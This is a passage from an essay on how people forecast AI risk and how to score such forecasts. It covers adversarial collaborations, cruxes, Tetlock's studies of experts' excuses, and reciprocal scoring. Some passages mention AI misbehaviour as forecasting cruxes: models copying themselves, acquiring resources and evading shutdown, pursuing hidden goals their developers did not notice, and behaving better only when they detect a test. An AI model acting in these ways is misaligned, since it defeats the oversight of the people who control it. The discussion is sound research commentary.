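D is the distance, and w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux (the geometric mean of their odds). The result is positive if the answer should bring the pair closer together and negative if it should drive them further apart.

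### The best shared crux

The question that best brought the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have every capability on a specified list.

- Devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help.
- Acquire resources effectively.
- Evade attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

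The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants under the aliases Yael and Blake.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (skeptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe risk now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

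The compromise probability of a yes is about 22%, so the expected gap is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is a little over one point less than the present gap. The researchers put the reduction at 5.35% on their logarithmic scale. This pair would move in the same direction by different amounts, ending closer together if the answer was no and further apart if it was yes.

The question stays open until the end of 2030, and as of December 2026 no evaluator seems to have announced a finding that covers all three abilities. There is evidence on some parts of the question. The UK AI Security Institute found in its 2025 RepliBench tests that leading models could do many of the separate tasks, such as renting cloud computers, but did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves unaided. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that result is weak evidence of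 what today's models can do.

It could also be hard to tell whether the question had resolved yes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the criteria confusing. The reader thought one of them would be much harder than the rest for a model that needs specialized hardware, because people would need a team of engineers to meet it. Tests that closely simulate real conditions count under the study's rules, and whoever runs them decides what "effective" means. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or a similar group would decide which projects count. The losing side would find it harder to dismiss a referee whom both camps had chosen.

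### Whose change of mind would matter

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put that risk at 5% or more. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates. The median skeptic's estimate would not change in response to those researchers.

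When trusted colleagues change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince a participant too, so following them need not be a sign of loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is likelier than simple deference, though their data can't rule deference out. A participant could check by asking whether the trusted colleagues' reasons would still be convincing if they came from a stranger.

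The question about the alignment researchers' opinions was also the strongest divergent crux due by 2030, meaning that its answer was expected to widen the disagreement the most. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. The skeptic in the pair would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't become less worried, so the gap was more likely to grow than to shrink.

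The median person in each camp would not change their forecast after several events that people often argue about, such as the US economy growing by 4% a year or the government requiring companies to test AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about how worldwide growth of more than 15% in a single year would affect the risk. Ten of the 22 thought it would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that people must have AI systems that powerful under control, and others that such systems must be close to dangerous.

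Both interpretations are reasonable, so after a boom either camp could claim to have been right. Writing down the direction beforehand prevents this. It's a small protection against motivated reasoning, and it would work even if no one in the study agreed with an opponent.

The forecasts were unstable. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the risk they had started with. Concerned participants also tended to expect that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts during the study because politicians had begun to pay attention. People may not know what would change their minds, so they can sincerely promise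 to update and then fail to do so.

### What the lack of agreement shows

People who start with different beliefs may fail to agree even if neither is reasoning badly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people can't continue to disagree if they start with the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's current probability and that the other is rational. The two camps started with different beliefs, so we can learn little about their disagreement from the theorem.

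Honest people who start from different probabilities can move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first person should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%, which widens the gap from 25 to 76 percentage points. To reach 25%, the skeptic would need evidence that is about 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Eight weeks of conversation are unlikely to produce evidence that strong, especially when many participants already knew the arguments.

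Skeptics may also remain unconvinced, without being biased, because they distrust long arguments. If they think elaborate theories about the future usually fail, hearing one more gives them no reason to change their minds, even if they can restate it accurately. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary proposed checking whether people concerned about AI trust long chains of reasoning on most other subjects too. If they do, they may be mistaken but aren't obviously biased. If they trust such reasoning only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The same test applies to skeptics who distrust theory when it predicts disaster but accept a long argument that market forces will keep AI safe.

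Another reader thought the difference came from the positions people had to defend. Someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts more of the same can point to the record. This could be true, and concerned people may have no particular preference for theory, but that doesn't make their long arguments any more reliable.

A reader also argued that the concerned side had stronger motives, because people who work on AI safety may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. This is plausible, but superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgment and may not want to look credulous. The study did not measure motives, and participants had chosen their own views, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from motivated reasoning. An experiment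 that assigned sides at random, like the one with Spamann's law students, would be better suited to measuring this.

The participants' failure to converge counts against the idea that they disagreed only because they hadn't talked enough. And if informed opponents still put the risk two hundred times lower, or higher, after hearing an argument for weeks, its supporters should at least ask whether it is as compelling as it feels.

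### Newcomers move more than experts

Arguments about AI risk change some people's minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard University before and after an hour-long event on the case for catastrophe. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

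In the surveys, people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table groups people by how much they said they knew about the arguments beforehand, and leaves out one person who had known nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
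|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The overall pattern, in which people who knew more changed their estimates less, is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fall among experts could easily be chance, since only two people lowered their estimates. The experts were also self-described. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the counterarguments. The experts may also have already taken the arguments into account, in which case hearing them again should not have moved them, but stubborn experts would produce the same result.

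The newcomers' change in views also doesn't show that they became more accurate. Their confidence rose too, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after they heard mainly one speaker. A talk by a persuasive optimist might have moved them as far the other way, and giving such a talk would be the natural turnabout test. The survey had no comparison group or follow-up, and some people may have given the answer that seemed expected. Soares also helped write the study, so it would have been a good candidate for an adversarial collaboration with a skeptic.

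The audience was also unusual in that half of them already put the risk at roughly even odds or higher, whereas the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave 5%. Kestin and Soares's results therefore can't explain why FRI's skeptics were still unpersuaded after 80 hours. They do suggest testing whether an argument about superintelligence is persuasive by trying it on people who haven't heard it, with a random half of them given the opposing case first.

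### When the two sides can run an experiment

A more successful collaboration had new data, which FRI's participants lacked. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, took up a dispute about how people judge crowds. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The camps disagreed about whether people overestimate it further when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewers live.

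The researchers used language models to extract each camp's claims, organize them and suggest experiments. People from both camps then refined the designs and published their plans in advance. The two experiments varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. Participants overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

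The AI tools may have helped, for example by seeming impartial, but the study didn't compare this collaboration with one that didn't use them. The experiments are a more likely reason for the convergence. Philip Tetlock took part in both this project and FRI's, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference in outcome. FRI's participants could exchange only arguments and forecasts, and most of their cruxes won't be resolved until 2030.

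People who disagree about AI can also publish jointly without running an experiment, as the writers of two opposed accounts of AI's future did in 2025 when they issued a statement of common ground. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems that speed up their own development and may soon escape human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a much stronger kind, and that the stronger kind would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody has yet solved AI alignment. The statement helps readers see that much of the dispute is about timing, as it was in FRI's study, but it includes no test that could prove either side wrong.

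The benevolence claim offers more scope for experiments because it implies something about systems weaker than a superintelligence. Suppose an optimist gives the claim a 70% chance of being true and a pessimist gives it 5%. They agree to run the test from the matrix of competing hypotheses, which compares a model trained on kind examples with an equally capable one trained on ruthless examples, and to repeat it with more capable pairs. If intelligence brings goodness, the model trained on ruthless examples should be kinder in more capable pairs, and behave more like the other model. The optimist gives this result a 60% chance, and the pessimist gives it 20%.

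| | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 70% | 5% | 65 |
| If the ruthless models become kinder | 80% | 13% | 67 |
| If they do not | 55% | 3% | 52 |

Each person's figures average to their current belief, and the expected gap is about 58 points. That would make this a better crux for them than the dangerous-capabilities question was for Yael and Blake. But these numbers are invented, and real opponents might give the experiment much less weight.

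The pessimist and the optimist might also agree to a test only because it doesn't threaten their views. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports a test from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can end in a compromise. The test may then concern a side issue, and some theories may need extra assumptions to predict anything. If ruthless models became kind, the pessimist could reply that a model too weak to resist its developers has good reason to behave well, and if they stayed ruthless, the optimist could reply that they were not yet intelligent enough to see what is right. Before training anything, the two should agree on how capable a model has to be for its behavior to count, and on how they will tell real kindness from good behavior under supervision.

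## Scoring dated forecasts and watching for excuses

Opponents who have agreed on a test can still explain away the result, and someone who predicts alone has nobody to object if they do the same. Scoring dated forecasts makes failures harder to explain away. The forecaster turns a claim into events that will or won't happen by a certain date, gives each a probability, says beforehand what failure would mean, and accepts the score when the date arrives. Weekly results let researchers measure the football fans' bias, though they didn't eliminate it.

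### From a claim to an indicator

Nobody can score the catastrophe claim or the benevolence claim directly, because both are about a system that doesn't exist yet. But a forecaster can score an indicator, an earlier event that the claim makes more likely. An indicator is usable only if the forecaster specifies the event, the deadline and who will judge whether it happened.

The catastrophe claim assumes that developers can't choose or foresee the goals that training produces. Someone who holds this view might accept the following indicator: by the end of 2028, an outside evaluator will report that a leading model, just before release, was pursuing a goal its developer hadn't intended or noticed.

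The benevolence claim implies that behavior improves with intelligence. Someone who holds this view might accept a test in which researchers give a small model and a much larger one the same training. The prediction is that the larger model will break rules it can correctly explain less than half as often as the small one does. If nobody publishes such an experiment by the end of 2028, the question is void.

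Each person then says how likely a yes would be if their claim were true and if it were false. The figures here are invented.

| | Catastrophe claim | Benevolence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim now | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of a yes if the claim is true | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of a yes if the claim is false | 60% | 50% |
| Forecast for the indicator | 88.5% | 71% |
| Belief in the claim after a yes | 97% | 79% |
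| Belief in the claim after a no | 83% | 48% |

The forecast for the indicator follows from the three rows above it:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule. If the answer is no, the believer in catastrophe gets a terrible Brier score of 0.78 on this question, but their belief in the claim should fall only to 83%. This is because the score measures how well they predicted the indicator, while the effect on their belief depends on the gap between 90% and 60%. If there were no gap, the indicator would be useless for testing the claim, however well they forecast it.

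Turning each claim into an indicator leaves part of it out. The catastrophe claim is about a system that could overpower its developers, but its indicator covers only a system that an evaluator can catch. If the answer is no, training may have worked, or the evaluator may also have missed the goal. In the other experiment, the larger model might behave better only because it is quicker to detect that it is being tested.

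Events that are easy to count can be even further from the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Its 339 experts come from universities, AI companies and policy organizations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which someone who finds the catastrophe claim absurd could also expect.

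The panel also estimated the probability of a disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This event is much closer to the claim, but the median expert gave it only a 1% chance by 2030, even assuming rapid progress. A forecaster who relied on this indicator would probably learn nothing from it for years.

Hopeful indicators have a similar weakness. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The lower death toll would show that AI was useful, but not that it cared about the sick, since an obedient tool could achieve the same thing.

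The wording of a forecast also matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was phrased, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A forecaster who settles the exact wording only after seeing the result can gain a lot by choosing a favorable one.

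### How experts explain their failures

Philip Tetlock asked specialists in politics and economics for forecasts and went back to them after the deadlines. In papers from 1998 and 1999, and in *Expert Political Judgment*, he described how experts managed to keep their theories after forecasts based on them had failed.

Some experts whose forecasts failed said they had been almost right. Those who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded, and would have done so if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Others said only the timing was off. An expert who had wrongly predicted that Canada would break up could say it still would. Others said the conditions for their forecast had not been met. Someone who had expected market reforms to produce growth might say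 the government had never properly carried them out.

Any of these excuses can be true. The coup might have succeeded, and Quebec's vote was very close. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the excuses selectively. Those whose forecasts had come true rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong. Experts also tended to remember giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, much as the trial lawyers misremembered their minimum goals.

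Tetlock also compared how much experts changed their minds after a failed forecast with how much they should have. He had asked them beforehand how likely various outcomes were if their own view was right, and how likely they were if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence each expert should lose after a failure. The foxes, with their many ideas, made about 59% of the required change, and the hedgehogs, with their one big idea, made about 19%.

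This is stronger evidence of bias than the excuses alone, because the experts had set the standard themselves. But it doesn't show their motive. A hedgehog may want to protect a reputation, or may find a familiar theory more convincing than a single surprise.

Another excuse on Tetlock's list is especially relevant to AI: some experts said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was safer than underestimating it. That can be a good reason for a cautious policy, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate if it gave 95% to something that didn't happen.

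### Writing down what failure would mean

A forecaster can rule out most of these excuses by answering them before the result is known.

| Excuse | Believer in catastrophe | Believer in benevolence | What to write beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost right | "The evaluator did find some odd behavior." | "The larger model broke rules 40% less often." | The exact threshold, and that a near miss counts as a miss |
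| Only the timing was off | "The next model will have hidden goals." | "The model wasn't large enough yet." | The probability for each later period, including "never" |
| The conditions were not met | "The evaluator didn't get enough access." | "The training examples taught it to cheat." | A complete list of what would void the question |

When a forecaster excuses a missed date by saying the event will just happen later, it is easy to calculate how much the miss should have changed the forecast. Suppose someone gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028, a 30% chance of happening between 2029 and 2035, and a 20% chance of never happening. If 2028 ends without it, the remaining probabilities rise to 60% and 40%. The forecaster can still say the event will probably happen, but the chance that it never will has doubled. A forecaster who leaves that chance at 20% has ignored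 the evidence.

LEAP soon had an "almost right" case. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because the written rule covered only initial releases and the models were already out. Someone who had predicted early restrictions could fairly feel that events were going their way, but the suspension didn't affect their score.

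A rule can also fail because what it measures disappears. In a survey about 2025, forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people too effectively. OpenAI then dropped that category from its safety framework, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records the question as unresolved. The organizers could have guarded against this by naming a substitute measure or choosing a measure that no AI company controlled.

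When a forecast gets the timing wrong, it is better to measure the error than to use it as an excuse. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had helped write. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Another way of averaging the same predictions would have given 75% or 84% at the time, but they thought it was a worse indicator and used the less flattering figure. They also calculated that at 65% of the pace, the rise to superintelligence that they had set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

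An outright concession is simpler still, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) provides an example. Its author had predicted that AI models would probably not play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In August, after two models had finished Pokémon games, the author wrote that the prediction already seemed to be false.

### Do the errors follow the wishes?

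If wishes bias predictions about AI, people's errors should lean toward what they want. One version of this idea can be tested without waiting for any outcome. It is the suspicion that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they die, which the writer Kevin Kelly named the "Maes–Garreau law". Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no cluster of dates shortly before the predictors' expected deaths.

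This is evidence against bias from one specific wish, but it wouldn't detect a hope that old and young predictors shared equally. Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when people made them. A date in that range is soon enough to be exciting and late enough that few people will remember the prediction, but it may also be what honest people say when they don't know.

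In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found no overall lean in their forecasts, which put six milestones too early and six too late.

Forecasts from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, turned out differently. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The figures below are from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

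| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | |
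| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in green technology. Wishful thinking could explain the second error, since most people would like cheap clean fuel, but it is harder to identify a wish that would explain the first. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Perhaps specialists generally expect a lot from their own fields because they know more, are enthusiasts, or both.

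Neither group was a reliable guide on its own. Individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

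### Company leaders, employees and worriers

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had made the same error to a somewhat lesser degree. Mostly, only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimates that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted quite well.

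Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd, who writes about AI risk and had argued that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027.

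Another scorekeeper was much harsher on the company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judged that four of five settled predictions had missed. Three of the four came from heads of AI companies:

- Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk had predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

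The two verdicts are compatible. A late event earns no credit in the ledger, while Todd considered how late it was. Similarly, *2025 in AI predictions* includes the judgment that Amodei was probably wrong but may not have been far off. Five famous predictions are also too few to show much, especially since the ledger selects for the loudest ones.

Leaders of AI companies gain customers, staff and investment when people expect fast progress, so their error is in the direction that benefits them. If money explained the error, their employees should also be more optimistic than other experts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. The subgroups were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but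 it gives little support to the idea that being paid by an AI company makes people expect faster progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and superforecasters. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups.

Leaders may therefore differ from their employees because their stake is larger, or because they make predictions in public. An employee answering a survey has little to gain from a bold answer, while a chief executive giving an interview is also promoting the company. Optimists may also be more likely to found or join such companies, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025).

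Worried forecasters have been tested too. The survey whose persuasion question was dropped had 421 participants, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for AI test scores in 2025 were mostly close. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

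We would expect forecasters who want their warnings vindicated to overestimate AI's growth and dangers, but these forecasters underestimated both. Their error about public opinion is consistent with wishful thinking, since many of them would like the public to worry more, but it may also come from spending all day with others who worry about AI.

| Group | A likely stake | Direction of error | Does it fit the stake? |
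|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | A reputation for sober judgment | Too slow on AI, too fast on green technology | Partly |
| Company leaders | Money, staff, public attention | Slightly too fast | Yes |
| Company employees | Pay and shares | Much like other experts | No |
| Mostly worried forecasters | Vindication of their warnings | Too low on revenue and biological risk, too high on public concern | Partly |
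| Authors of the *AI 2027* scenario | Vindication of their warnings | Too fast | Yes |

This table can't prove that a stake caused an error. The second column is the weakest, because it is easy to think of a motive once the error is known. If the worried forecasters had overestimated revenue, the table would have listed that error as fitting their stake. If superforecasters had overestimated the speed of AI progress, someone would have said they wanted to look modern. For a fair test, researchers would have to write down which way they expect each group to err before scoring the forecasts.

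The errors are also not independent. Nearly all the errors about AI happened because AI improved faster than most people expected, so anyone who started with a low estimate looks biased on dozens of questions at once. The table can still provide evidence against a simple theory, such as the view that people who fear AI always exaggerate its progress.

A claim needs checking even when the person or company making it has an obvious stake in the answer. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose something if AI could predict as well as they do. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed superforecasters about when this would happen, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's summary didn't match the full report. A few months later, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters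 on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up on that test. The complaint could still be right, and a reader would have to compare the summary with the full report to find out.

### Changing a forecast after a surprise

Tetlock's experts were slow to revise their forecasts, so it matters whether LEAP's forecasters revised theirs when AI kept beating their expectations. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts also expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by 2030. According to Todd, it reached 94% in September 2026.

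In spring 2026, the panel again rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.20 points for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The superforecasters had started below the experts and nearly caught up.

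Nobody can say whether 0.39 points was enough, because the forecasters hadn't written down how much a surprise of this size should move them. Their newer forecasts may still have been too cautious. In the same survey, they predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were between three and four hours, and a model passed three hours before the survey closed.

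A person's successive forecasts shouldn't keep moving in the same predictable direction, and a reader can check this before the outcome is known. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2025 most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates later, while in early 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it sooner. The incentives from their jobs and reputations presumably didn't reverse in between, so news about AI explains both moves more easily than a fixed stake does.

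### What a good record can't settle

All these scores are for short-run questions, and the forecasters who did well on such questions in the XPT did not agree about superintelligence, which makes the scores less useful. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a good score so far is no reason to favor either the worried forecasters or the calm ones.

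The result may partly reflect limited data, since the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations and there were only 38 questions. But even a stronger forecasting record might not help much in judging the catastrophe and benevolence claims. A person can predict test scores well from a sense of how fast AI is improving, yet have no insight into what a system would do once it no longer had to obey.

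The surprises still matter for people whose low risk estimates depended on slow progress. FRI's skeptics estimated a tiny risk by 2100 partly because they thought AI would take centuries to displace people as the main force shaping the future, and they now have a reason to reconsider that timeline. The surprises don't test the view that superintelligence would be safe whenever it arrived.

### Questions that resolve late or never

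Reciprocal scoring is the best-known attempt to reward good answers to questions without outcomes. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock proposed it in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question separately.
2. Each person predicts the median answer of the other group.
3. The closer they come to it, the better their score.

Forecasters can be scored on how closely they guess another group's answer. If that group is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to guess its answer is to try equally hard. In an experiment with questions that did resolve, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used the method for the long-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

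The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put effort into a question, but not that their answers about superintelligence are right, because it used questions on which skilled forecasters had some reason to converge on the truth. If everyone in both groups has the same bias, the method rewards them for repeating it. For example, a forecaster who privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but expects the other group to say 1%, gets the best score by answering 1%. The method could therefore penalize the one person who had overcome the shared bias.

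Other questions rely on a future vote. LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence resolves when more than half the panel agrees that it exists. This guarantees an answer, but the forecast is then partly about the voters. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, although the question had asked how panelists would describe the situation in 2030. If every panelist expected about 23% of the others to choose "rapid", all of them could be nearly certain that "rapid" would lose the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

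Conditional forecasts connect a near event to a distant one. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with FRI, eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how AI progress and its effects on society would change if AI systems achieved various test results. Such forecasts make people say in advance which results would change their expectations. But nobody can score a forecast if the test result it depends on never occurs, and even if it does, the long-run prediction may take decades to check.

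AI forecasters could answer thousands of such questions cheaply, though Yang's experiments suggest that they can also be biased toward their existing beliefs. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Whether they do as well on conditional questions is still unknown.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Once the questions resolve, FRI will be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years view the long-run risks differently from those who forecast badly.
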